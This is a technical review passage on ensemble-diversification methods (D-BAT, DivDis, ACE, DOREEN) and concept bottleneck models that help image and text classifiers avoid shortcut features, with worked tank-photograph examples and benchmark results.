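*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduces D-BAT, short for "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training", and justifies it with a worst-case argument. Programmers cannot measure a trained network's error on unlabelled target data, but they can bound it if some function fits both the source and the target labels. The error is the network's disagreement with that function on the target data. Because that function also fits the source labels, the error is at most the network's disagreement with the source-fitting function that disagrees with it most. D-BAT tries to find that most-disagreeing function and keeps it as a second candidate.

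For an unlabelled image x, the agreement penalty is

A(x) = −ln [ p₁(yes) p₂(no) + p₁(no) p₂(yes) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The bracket holds the chance that the networks would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first network gives a bright, empty field a 90% chance of containing a tank. If the second also says 90%, the chance of disagreement is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second says 10%, the chance of disagreement rises to 0.82 and the penalty drops to 0.20.

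The networks train one after another:

1. Train the first network in the ordinary way. On the tank photographs it would probably learn brightness.
2. Freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
3. Train a second network to minimise its loss on the source labels plus α times the average penalty on the unlabelled images.
4. To get a third, freeze the first two and penalise agreement with each of them.

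Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both networks at once and found it unstable. They also keep the networks completely separate, so that the second can still use a feature the first discarded.

They prove that the method works in a simplified setting with two yes-or-no features that agree on all the source data. If the first network has learned one feature, and the unlabelled data cover the combinations missing from the source data, the second network will rely on the other feature alone. In the tank example, suppose the unlabelled photographs are all dim tanks or bright, empty fields. The first network, having learned brightness, answers "no" to the dim tanks and "yes" to the empty fields. Four rules fit the source labels, but only "tank" contradicts the first network on all these photographs, so the second network must learn that rule.

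The unlabelled images don't have to show the same objects as the source data. In one experiment, the networks had to tell cars from trucks, each joined to a handwritten digit that revealed the answer. The unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things, but no cars or trucks. But poorly chosen images can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled photographs came from a different camera, the second network could classify by brightness on pictures from the old camera and reverse its answers on pictures from the new one. It would then fit every label and disagree with the first network on the unlabelled photographs without learning anything about tanks. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning another feature.

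### What the penalties do to the correct answer

DivDis and D-BAT apply their penalties to all the unlabelled images, including those on which the correct candidates agree. How much this matters depends on the mix rate.

Take 100 target photographs: 45 bright ones with tanks, 45 dim ones without, 5 dim ones with tanks, and 5 bright ones without. The ideal result is one head that detects tanks and another that detects brightness. These heads disagree on 10 photographs, a mix rate of 0.1. Each answers "yes" to 50 photographs, so independent heads would give each of the four pairs of answers to 25. The actual counts are 45, 45, 5 and 5, and the mutual information is

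2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

The table compares this pair with three others. The D-BAT column assumes that both networks are 99% sure of every answer.

| Pair | Photographs on which they disagree | Mutual information (DivDis) | Average D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bright" and "bright" | 0 | 1 bit | 3.92 |
| "tank" and "bright" | 10 | 0.53 bits | 3.53 |
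| two independent heads | 50 | 0 bits | 1.97 |
| "bright" and "dim" | 100 | 1 bit | 0.02 |

The pair "tank" and "bright" minimizes neither penalty. DivDis pushes the shared information from 0.53 bits towards zero, and reaching zero would require 40 more disagreements. D-BAT pushes the number of disagreements from 10 towards 100. A second network could also reduce its D-BAT penalty to 0.69 by assigning a probability of 50% to every input.

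Training on the source labels counteracts this pressure, because the 90 photographs on which the correct heads agree look just like source photographs. Heads that disagree on them usually have to get source labels wrong too, unless they find a way to tell the two sets apart. The outcome therefore depends on the weight of the penalty. Daniels and colleagues note that the D-BAT experiments used weights between 0.0001 and 0.01. With a weight of 0.01, a second network that hedged on every target photograph would reduce its penalty by only about 0.03, and hedging on the source data too would increase its loss there by more than that.

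*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* works out the same conflict exactly for straight boundaries in a plane. The first classifier has learned the shortcut, and each method then trains a second one (DivDis was modified to do this). When the shortcut is wrong on every unlabelled example (a mix rate of 1), D-BAT finds the intended rule and DivDis finds a diagonal boundary that combines both features. When the shortcut is wrong on half the examples, DivDis finds the intended rule, while D-BAT finds the exact reverse of the shortcut, even though that rule contradicts the source labels. So the two penalties work best with different kinds of unlabelled data, and programmers without target labels may not know which kind they have.

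### ACE: disagreement on a few examples

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE, the "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", to require only limited disagreement. (Aligned AI, the company behind the tank demonstration, partly funded the work, and a patent is pending.) They reasoned that heads with different random weights already differ a little, and that these differences should be largest on images where the candidate features imply different labels. ACE finds those images and amplifies the differences.

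The programmers choose a lower bound r̄ for the mix rate. A bound of 0.1 states that the candidates disagree on at least 10% of the target data. With two heads there are two ways to disagree, "yes, no" and "no, yes", which the method treats as two groups. (With F heads there are 2^F − 2 groups, so four heads already have 14.) Each training step then goes like this:

1. For each target image x and each group g, compute the probability that the heads give that combination of answers. This is the product of the heads' separate probabilities: p_g(x) = Πⱼ pⱼ(cⱼ | x), where cⱼ is the answer that the group assigns to head j.
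2. In each group, select the k images with the highest probability, where k is the number of target images multiplied by the group's share of r̄, rounded down.
3. Treat the group's answers as if they were correct labels for the selected images, and compute the loss
 L_T = Σ_g (λ_g / k) Σₓ Σⱼ −ln pⱼ(cⱼ | x)
 where x runs over the selected images, j over the heads, and λ_g is a weight for the group.
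4. Add the ordinary loss on the source data, adjust all the heads and the shared network together, and select images afresh in the next batch.

Suppose one head gives a dim tank a 55% chance of being a tank and the other gives it 45%. The probability of "yes, no" is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. For a bright tank that both heads give a 99% chance, it is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The dim tank is therefore far more likely to be selected, and training then moves the first head's probability for it towards 1 and the second's towards 0. If the bright tank isn't selected, it adds nothing to L_T, so both heads can keep classifying it as a tank.

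In the experiments with pictures and text, each target batch held 64 examples. With a bound of 0.1 divided equally between the groups, ACE selected three examples for each group and ignored the others. Daniels and colleagues raised the bound gradually from zero during training, because the heads have barely learned the task at the start and selecting the full number of examples then would include some on which the heads differ only by chance.

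Dividing the bound equally can go wrong if one kind of disagreement is rare. In the paper's version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where hair colour is the intended feature and gender the shortcut, one group makes up 49% of the target data and the other 1%. If each group had a quota of 5%, most of the photographs in the smaller group's quota wouldn't belong to that group. For unbalanced data, a variant of the method therefore uses a single quota and fills it with the most likely disagreements of either kind.

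Treating the selected answers as firm labels also lets the heads train together, without the instability that made D-BAT train its networks in turn. Training in turn can also fail when neither feature is much easier to learn than the other, because the first network may learn a blend, and disagreeing with a blend does not isolate either feature. Firm labels also push each head's boundary away from the selected images and into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts tend to have their boundaries in such regions. If so, the heads are more likely to learn "tank" and "bright" than mixtures of the two. DivDis lacks this effect because neither of its penalties requires a head to be confident. The assumption suits tanks better than brightness, because photographs taken at dusk would fill the gap between bright and dim and leave no empty region for a boundary.

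### ACE as a proper scoring rule

On the 100 photographs, a bound of 0.1 gives each group a quota of five. The correct pair of heads ranks the five dim tanks highest in one group and the five bright, empty fields highest in the other. If the heads make these predictions with full confidence, L_T is zero, its lowest possible value. The ten real disagreements are therefore enough to minimize L_T, and ACE does not push the heads to disagree on more photographs.

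Daniels and colleagues express this by saying that ACE is a proper scoring rule. They write S(p, q) for the loss of a set of heads p when the true concepts are q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p

In other words, no wrong set of heads has a lower loss than the correct one. They prove that, for two concepts, ACE meets this definition exactly when the bound for each group is no higher than the group's true share of the target data. The correct heads can then fill each group's quota with images that belong to it. With a bound of 0.2, the quota is ten per group, but only five photographs show dim tanks. The other five selected must be photographs that the correct heads place in other groups, so the loss penalises the correct heads for accurate answers.

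For the DivDis penalty, the condition is that the mix rate has one particular value,

r* = p₁(no) p₂(yes) + p₁(yes) p₂(no)

which is the rate at which two independent concepts would disagree. It is 0.5 when each concept applies to half the images. If each applied to only a tenth, it would be 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, so for rare features DivDis is suited to a much lower mix rate. For D-BAT the condition is a mix rate of exactly 1. ACE's condition is easier to meet, because it allows a whole range of mix rates above the bound.

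But being proper is a weak property, because other sets of heads can tie with the correct one. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training is also proper in this sense. It gives "tank" and "bright" the lowest possible loss on the source data, but it gives two copies of "bright" the same loss. ACE rules out the two copies, but the last two pairs in the table can also reach zero on L_T, because both contain at least five disagreements of each kind. Only the source labels and the network's own tendencies favor the correct pair over these. The proof therefore shows that ACE won't push the heads away from the right answer once they have it, but it doesn't show that training will reach that answer. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can still learn to disagree over something irrelevant.

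The proof also applies to a ranking of the whole target set, whereas training ranks one small batch at a time. If 5% of the target images are dim tanks, a random batch of 64 has fewer than three of them about 37% of the time. In such a batch, a bound of 0.1 would force at least one unsuitable image into the group, even though the bound is correct for the target data as a whole. So it is safer to set the bound somewhat below the mix rate the programmers expect.

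If programmers have no idea what mix rate to expect, Daniels and colleagues suggest training with a range of bounds and checking the total loss on held-out source and target images, which requires no target labels. The loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then rise. In their tests, this check gave a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on more realistic ones, but they used the true answers to decide how large a rise to tolerate.

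### Generated images and richer features

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabelled images on which the candidate features predict different labels, and such images may be expensive or impossible to collect. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) proposes generating them with a diffusion model, which learns to produce new images resembling its training set. The members of the ensemble are then trained to disagree on these synthetic images, which serve as counterfactuals because they show how the data might have looked with the features combined differently. The paper reports that this makes the ensemble about as diverse as methods that use additional real data do.

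*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) describes ensembles of 100 image networks trained under three conditions. The first penalized agreement on real images in which the features were uncorrelated, the second penalized agreement on generated images, and the third had no penalty. This comparison separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the images. The approach needs a generator that can produce combinations of features missing from its training data. A generator that copied the tank photographs faithfully would produce only bright tanks and dim, empty woods, and the networks would be penalized for agreeing on images whose labels are not in doubt.

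Another approach is to make the shared network retain more features before anyone fits the heads. Leng, Chen and colleagues, in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (2026), found that a network can lose features during ordinary training. They trained a network on coloured digits for 1,000 passes through the data and measured the diversity of its internal features every five passes. Diversity and accuracy on shifted test data both rose early in training, then declined.

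Earlier methods of this kind learn new features from the examples that the network still gets wrong. Leng and colleagues prove that one such method gains nothing over ordinary training when the shortcut fits the source labels almost perfectly, because there are hardly any errors to learn from. Their own method, DOREEN, trains several networks side by side on the source data and penalizes similar features both within each network and between networks. It then joins the networks' features into one list and trains a simple classifier on it.

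The paper measures diversity by building a table of the similarities between features and taking its determinant, a single number computed from all the entries. For two features with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for duplicates and 1 for unrelated features. (The paper's formula adds the determinant to a loss that training minimises, which would reward duplicates, so the sign is presumably reversed in practice.) The paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a second network can learn an informative feature the first lacks if the weight on diversity is large enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

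DOREEN could supply DivDis or ACE with a shared network that still contains the intended feature, but it measures similarity on source images, where the intended feature and the shortcut may be hard to tell apart. If "tank" and "bright" were both 1 for every bright photograph of a tank and 0 for every dim photograph of empty woods, DOREEN would treat them as duplicates. It can separate them only through variation within a class, such as how bright each photograph is or how much of the tank is visible.

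## How reliably do these methods find the intended feature?

Researchers test these methods on datasets where they know both the intended feature and the shortcut. They train the heads on source data where the two features agree, then score each head on target examples where the features often disagree. If all four combinations of the two features are equally common in the target data, a head that has learned the shortcut still gets half the answers right, so 50% accuracy on the intended feature can mean that a method has failed completely.

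### The first tests

Lee and colleagues relied mainly on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs. The classifier must separate landbirds from waterbirds, but most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so the background is a shortcut. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from the source data to make the correlation complete, and called the result Waterbirds-CC.

DivDis, which trains heads to give independent answers, reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on this dataset with two heads. Two ordinary networks reached 34.8%, and the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues reached 33.4%. Using a few target labels to pick the better of the two ordinary networks raised their result only to 36.0%, so the advantage of DivDis came from how it trained the heads, not from the extra labels. On pictures that joined a car or truck to a handwritten digit, DivDis scored over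 75%, while ordinary training and two methods designed for incomplete correlation did no better than chance.

The results were more mixed when the source data contained exceptions. On the original Waterbirds, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% or 81.0%, depending on whether Lee and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group or average accuracy. On CelebA, the celebrity photographs with hair colour as the intended feature, it reached 55.0% either way. JTT, an older method that retrains with more weight on the examples it first got wrong, reached 81.1% on CelebA with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, but only 40.6% with settings chosen by average accuracy. DivDis was less sensitive to tuning, but 55% is only slightly better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

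Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on Camelyon17, a collection of about 456,000 labelled tissue images, using unlabelled images from a hospital outside the source data. DivDis classified 90.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 86.7% for the next best method. Nobody had identified a particular shortcut in those images, so the result shows that DivDis worked on images from a new hospital, but not which features its heads had learned.

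Aligned AI, the company behind the tank demonstration, released a benchmark called HappyFaces in 2022. Its announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, describes pictures of smiling or unsmiling faces with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the source data the word always matches the expression, but the unlabelled data contain all four combinations. Entrants must produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word, without knowing which the programmers want.

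A system can score 0.75 on this benchmark without separating the two features. For instance, if both heads learned to read the word, they would get every word and half the expressions right, which averages to 0.75. The company's method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. The announcement compared it with DivDis, which suits higher mix rates. The company had not yet published its method, so outsiders could not check the result.

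HappyFaces is also easier than most real cases because its two features, the face and the word, are easy to separate. One commenter asked what would stop an entrant from cropping each picture so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. (The reply was that organisers would ask people not to cheat.) Another pointed out that a program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and use the source labels to recognise two of them, which would be enough to build both classifiers. In the tank example, by contrast, sunlight falls on both the tank and the woods, so cropping can't remove the brightness and keep the tank.

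### ACE at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025, when they published ACE, which makes the heads disagree only on a limited number of target examples. They used six datasets with complete correlation:

| Dataset | Intended feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Grid | one coordinate of a point | the other coordinate |
| FMNIST-MNIST | clothing, top or bottom | handwritten digit, 0 or 1 |
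| CIFAR-MNIST | car or truck | handwritten digit, 0 or 1 |
| Waterbirds-CC | type of bird | land or water background |
| CelebA-CC | hair colour | gender |
| Multi-NLI-CC-Binary | whether two sentences contradict each other | negation words |

They tested mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 in the target data. For each combination of dataset, mix rate and method, they trained two heads three times from different random starts. They measured how much better the heads did than ordinary training, counting accuracy on both the intended feature and the shortcut. They tested two versions of ACE, one with a lower bound of 0.1 on the mix rate and one with a lower bound of 0.5.

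ACE 0.1 beat every other method when the true mix rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. ACE 0.5 performed best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at 0.5. D-BAT, which trains each new network to disagree with the earlier ones, peaked at 1.0. Both peaks match what the mathematics of the methods' penalties predicts. D-BAT had a low median accuracy at every mix rate, which Daniels and colleagues attribute to datasets on which its first network learned a blend of the two features.

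No version of any method therefore worked well at every mix rate. ACE 0.1's performance declined even though its bound was correct at every rate in the experiment. When half the target examples are disagreements, a bound of 0.1 makes the heads use only a fifth of them, which was apparently often too few to separate the two features.

The design was stricter than usual because Daniels and colleagues chose their settings without any target labels, using the total loss on held-out source and target data. This loss predicted test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT it was a good predictor only near the mix rates that suit them. Lee and colleagues had reported that accuracy on held-out source data was good enough for tuning DivDis, but they had checked this on datasets with exceptions to the correlation. When the correlation is complete, source accuracy can't show that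 a head has learned the shortcut. In the six-dataset test, source loss did not predict how well DivDis did, and ACE tended to do worse on target data when its source loss was lower.

Other choices still depended on knowledge that programmers may lack. ACE used a separate quota for each kind of disagreement on the three datasets where both kinds were equally common, and a single shared quota on the other three. Swapping the two changed the results significantly. Daniels and colleagues also tuned the weight of each penalty at the datasets' default mix rates, typically close to 0.5, and kept that weight for the other mix rates. They say that early trials found the best settings varied little between mix rates. The best weights did vary between datasets, and for DivDis they ranged from 1 on the grid to 64 on the sentences.

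### Waterbirds with exceptions

Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds dataset, where a few source photographs show a bird on the wrong background. They trained each head only on the bird labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the variation between runs after the ± sign.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
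| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

The worst-group figures come from so few runs that they allow only rough comparisons. ACE 0.5 and DivDis probably did better than ordinary training. The 3.2-point gap between them is much smaller than the variation in DivDis's results, so it could easily be due to chance. The 2.8 points by which ACE 0.1 beat ordinary training could also easily be due to chance.

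ACE 0.5 has a clearer lead on the background, with 90.7% accuracy against 72.9% for DivDis. Background accuracy matters even to a programmer who only wants a bird classifier, because they need to recognise both heads to choose between them. A head that gets 73% of backgrounds right has probably learned a blend of bird and background.

In a second version of the experiment, one head learned from the bird labels and the other from labels for the background. This raised D-BAT's average accuracy on birds from 60.2% to 89.6%, probably because its first network then learned the background more purely, giving the next network a clearer feature to disagree with. ACE 0.5 reached 75.6 ± 7.0% on the worst group. However, programmers can only supply such labels if they already know what the shortcut is.

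For comparison, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 86.7% for JTT and 86.5% for Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Both learn from the exceptions in the source data. Their scores also depend on validation photographs with labelled backgrounds, which the researchers used to select the version with the best worst-group accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, JTT dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% when it was tuned using only average accuracy. ACE 0.5 scored 70.9% without using target labels for tuning, so it is less far behind than it looks.

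Tuning may also explain why DivDis scored 67.7% here but over 80% in its original paper, where Lee and colleagues used labelled target data to choose its settings. If so, DivDis is less useful to people who don't have such labels.

In all these experiments, Daniels and colleagues used test labels to decide which head to score against which feature, so their results are what a programmer would get by always matching heads and features correctly. Two of the six authors work for Aligned AI, which partly funded the research, and this is a reason to want an independent replication.

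### Independent tests

Harold Benoit, Liangze Jiang and colleagues, none of whom had worked on either method, tested DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They too assumed a perfect judge, scoring whichever head or network did best on the test data.

They first varied the unlabelled data, using the pictures of cars and trucks joined to handwritten digits. D-BAT did best when the digit was wrong in every unlabelled picture, and DivDis did best when it was wrong in half of them. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points in other conditions, and changing the penalty weight or the number of heads did not make up the loss. Daniels and colleagues later found the same pattern on more datasets, so this is one of the better-supported results in the field.

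Benoit and colleagues then kept the data fixed and varied the network's design and pretraining. They tested the networks on two tasks, Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, which contains 65 categories of everyday objects. On Office-Home, the networks learned from product photographs and clip art and then classified ordinary photographs. The second-best network scored between 10 and 20 points lower than the best, and no single network was best on both tasks.

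Programmers can't rely on scores from ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, to choose a network. The top-scoring network did much worse than the best choice in every case, and the third-place network failed completely with DivDis on both tasks. Finding the right network may therefore take an extensive search, and programmers need some labelled target data to tell when they have found it.

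A natural remedy is to train more heads, in the hope that one of them will be right. Benoit and colleagues tested this with the second-best networks. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1% whether it trained two, three, four or five networks. DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. On Office-Home, D-BAT gained 0.7 points from the extra networks and DivDis lost 2.8. With 64 heads, DivDis did worse still. (Training 64 networks with D-BAT would have been prohibitively expensive.)

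The best network also depends on the unlabelled data, as Benoit and colleagues showed with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They divided the ten classes into two groups of five, and made this the intended rule.
2. They found two other ways of dividing the images. A simple network called an MLP readily learns one of them, and a ResNet18, a network designed for images, readily learns the other. These served as shortcuts.
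3. They trained only on images for which all three rules give the same answer, so the correlation was complete.
4. They prepared two sets of unlabelled images. In one, the MLP's shortcut was always wrong and the ResNet's was wrong half the time. In the other, it was the reverse.

With the first set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using the MLP and 56.7% using the ResNet. With the second, it reached 55.4% using the MLP and 77.0% using the ResNet. D-BAT did well only when the shortcut its network preferred was wrong on every unlabelled image. A programmer who switches to a newer network could therefore lose 20 or 30 points with the same data. Benoit and colleagues built this case deliberately and did not repeat it with DivDis, so it shows that such a drop can happen, but not how often.

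There is little newer independent evidence. When Leng and colleagues tested DOREEN in 2026, they included the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues but left out DivDis and D-BAT, because both need unlabelled target data, which they consider expensive and often impractical to obtain. On three versions of a task with coloured digits, where colour is the shortcut, they passed the features from each method to the same second training stage. In the version with the strongest shortcut, accuracy was 51.9% with the gradient penalty, 51.5% with a plain ensemble and 56.7% with DOREEN, while guessing would give about 50%. Lee and colleagues similarly found that the gradient penalty was no better than a plain ensemble on Waterbirds-CC. No group outside the original collaboration appears to have published a test of ACE.

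### Why disagreement is not enough

The sensitivity to networks has a theoretical explanation. A neural network is flexible enough to fit the source labels and still give almost any combination of answers to new images. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n target images, or over a million for just 20, and disagreement rules out very few of them.

Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n target images, there can be as many as 2n − 1 candidates that all disagree with one another on at least half the images, although none of them gets more than half right. The tank example shows how this can happen. Take four photographs from the field, two of dim tanks and two of bright, empty fields:

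| Candidate | Dim tank 1 | Dim tank 2 | Bright field 1 | Bright field 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tank" (intended) | yes | yes | no | no | 4 |
| "bright" | no | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| "tank or bright" | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| "tank and bright" | no | no | no | no | 2 |
| A | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| B | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| C | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| D | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |

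Apart from "tank", there are seven candidates, and any two of them disagree on at least two of the four photographs. If a system found only these seven, its list would look diverse but would not include a tank detector, so even a programmer with perfect knowledge could not choose one.

Candidates A to D have no simple description. A network could produce them by using accidental details of individual photographs, such as a leaning tree in one and a puddle in another. They fit the source labels as well as "tank" does, but they disagree with "bright" only moderately, while "tank" contradicts it on all four photographs. The DivDis penalty would therefore be lower for the pair "bright" and A than for "bright" and "tank".

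Large sets of equally accurate models are also easy to produce in practice. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) adds layers to a trained network to adjust the strength of its internal signals. It then searches, without retraining the network, for adjustments that change its predictions but keep its accuracy. The search found many such variants on handwritten digits, chest X-rays for pneumonia and CIFAR-10. A variant can differ from the original without relying on a feature a doctor could name.

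Better optimisation would not solve this problem. Training can't directly maximise the number of images on which two networks disagree, because that number changes in jumps, so engineers use a smooth loss instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proves that minimising some common losses of this kind need not produce the most disagreement, even with unlimited data, a flaw it calls Bayes inconsistency. The paper proposes a replacement and mentions D-BAT among the methods that might benefit. But where "tank" and "bright" agree on most target images, a method that maximised disagreement more effectively would move further from the right pair.

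DivDis and D-BAT find recognisable features in many tests, so something besides disagreement must lead them to those features. Benoit and colleagues investigated this with an agreement score, which measures how well a rule fits the natural tendencies of a given type of network. The candidates that both methods found had high scores. The disagreement penalty makes the second head differ from the first, while the network's tendencies largely determine how it differs. Pretraining shapes those tendencies, which would explain why changing the pretraining can worsen results so much.

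Those preferences only partly match human categories. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes a classifier that represents each class by several typical points, called prototypes, and shows the ten validation photographs closest to each waterbird prototype. One set consists of gulls standing upright and one hooded merganser, a duck probably included because of its shape. Another combines grebes, auklets, guillemots and terns, all compact and often shown against land. A person can see what the photographs in each set have in common, but the second set mixes species, body shape and background. If a head relied on a mixture like that, a programmer would have trouble saying whether it was the feature they meant.

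### More heads need more disagreement examples

Real data may contain more than one shortcut. The photographs of tanks might differ from the other photographs in brightness, season, camera and time of day, and a system would then need several heads. ACE's formulation quickly becomes unworkable as the number of heads grows.

With F heads there are 2^F − 2 patterns of disagreement, because all the heads agree in two of the 2^F possible patterns of answers. From N target images, with a bound r̄ on the mix rate, ACE by default selects

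k = ⌊ N · r̄ / (2^F − 2) ⌋

images for each pattern, where the brackets mean rounding down. For target batches of 64, the quotas are:

| Heads | Patterns of disagreement | Images per pattern, bound 0.1 | Images per pattern, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 0 | 0 |

With a bound of 0.1 and four or more heads, the quota rounds down to zero, so ACE selects nothing and training does not push the heads to differ.

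Larger batches help only up to a point. A collection of 1,000 target images with a mix rate of 0.1 contains 100 disagreement examples. Ten heads have 1,022 possible disagreement patterns, so at least 922 patterns have no example. If an engineer selected one image for each pattern anyway, most of the images would carry false labels. At the same mix rate, one example of each pattern would require 10,220 images even if all the patterns were equally common, which is unlikely.

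The variant with a single quota avoids rounding to zero. In a batch of 64 with a bound of 0.1, it selects the seven most likely combinations of image and pattern. But the seven don't have to show different patterns, so the loss could be satisfied even if one head disagreed with the other nine and those nine remained identical.

The difficulty comes from how ACE counts patterns, not from the task itself. To tell ten candidates apart, each pair only needs to disagree on one image. Four well-chosen images could separate all 45 pairs, because four yes-or-no answers have 16 combinations. DivDis and D-BAT already compare heads in pairs, but DivDis also got worse with many heads, so comparing pairs does not solve the problem by itself. Daniels and colleagues define ACE for any number of heads but tested it with two.

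### Are human concepts natural ones?

Daniels and colleagues respond to the argument that disagreement permits too many candidates by noting that ACE is biased towards boundaries in regions with few examples. They assume that human concepts have such boundaries, and support this with the natural abstractions hypothesis, which John Wentworth described in 2020. It holds that very different learners, human or artificial, will settle on many of the same concepts because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. They also cite the similar "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks trained in different ways come to represent the world alike.

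If this is right, the table of seven candidates is less worrying than it looks. Tanks form a real cluster, unlike the things picked out by a rule that depends on a leaning tree and a puddle. A method biased towards clusters would therefore find "tank" long before candidate A.

The Waterbirds results fit this account. ACE 0.5 and DivDis started from the same type of network, and ACE 0.5 learned a much purer background classifier. The toy grid results also fit, but Daniels and colleagues had changed the grid in ACE's favour by adding gaps between the quadrants. In Lee and colleagues' version, the points filled each quadrant evenly. In the new version, they form four tight clusters, each in the middle of a quadrant. A horizontal or vertical boundary now passes through empty space, while the diagonal one, which blends the two coordinates, cuts through two clusters. Success on this grid therefore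 shows only that ACE can use gaps between concepts where they exist.

Benoit and colleagues' findings count against a strong version of the hypothesis. If the same concepts were natural for every good network, changing the pretraining should not lower performance by 10 or 20 points. But they tested DivDis and D-BAT, which don't look for gaps the way ACE does. The ACE experiments on images all used a ResNet50, so they can't show whether ACE is less sensitive to the choice of network. Running ACE on the same range of networks would test this directly and take fairly little compute.

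Even if human concepts are natural, so are many irrelevant ones, such as the make of camera. To stop heads from disagreeing over such features, Daniels and colleagues suggest a penalty, borrowed from other work on shifts in data, that makes the network represent source and target images in similar ways. But the penalty might also remove useful information, because dim tanks occur only in the target data and so are one of the differences between the two sets.

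Programmers also have to choose ACE's bound. To infer the mix rate from the loss on held-out data, Daniels and colleagues took the highest bound at which the loss stayed below a threshold, set at the 20% mark. This worked reasonably well, but they call the threshold "somewhat ad-hoc", and the procedure takes many training runs.

A programmer willing to label some target data could estimate the mix rate more directly. If ordinary training produces a classifier that relies only on the shortcut, the classifier's error rate on a random sample of target images is roughly the mix rate, and a hundred labels would easily distinguish 10% from 50%. If the classifier relies on a blend of the shortcut and the intended feature, as D-BAT's first network sometimes did, its error rate will usually underestimate the mix rate. An underestimate is safer for ACE, whose accuracy fell most when the bound was above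 the true mix rate.

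## Can candidate features be described in words instead?

Heads don't come with names, so programmers have to work out what each one detects from its answers, usually by looking at images on which two heads disagree. Some researchers have instead built systems that list their features in words, such as "bright sky", "caterpillar tracks" and "gun barrel", so that programmers can cross out any they didn't intend the classifier to use. Nobody has to train these features to disagree, but each one must correspond to a single idea and have the right name. The designs differ mainly in who supplies the names.

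### Names chosen before training

In a concept bottleneck model, experts first write a list of concepts. The network predicts those concepts, then predicts the label from them alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They used it to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. They also used it to identify 200 species of bird, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

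The method has four steps:

1. Experts choose k concepts, and people label every training example with them.
2. Engineers take an ordinary network and resize one of its layers to k units, one for each concept.
3. Training adjusts the first part of the network, g, so that each unit predicts its concept.
4. The second part, f, learns to predict the label from the k units. For an image x, the answer is f(g(x)).

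Engineers can train the two parts independently, so that f learns from the true concept labels. They can also train them in sequence, so that f learns from the predictions of a finished g. The third option is to train both at once by minimising

L(label) + λ Σⱼ L(concept j)

where λ sets how much the concept labels count.

A user can overwrite a concept that the network got wrong, and the final answer changes accordingly. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten X-ray concepts with the recorded values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. A programmer who thinks a concept is irrelevant could also delete its unit and retrain f.

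Koh and colleagues tested the models against a shortcut by cutting the birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species always appeared on its own type of background. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds. An ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, while the three bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%.

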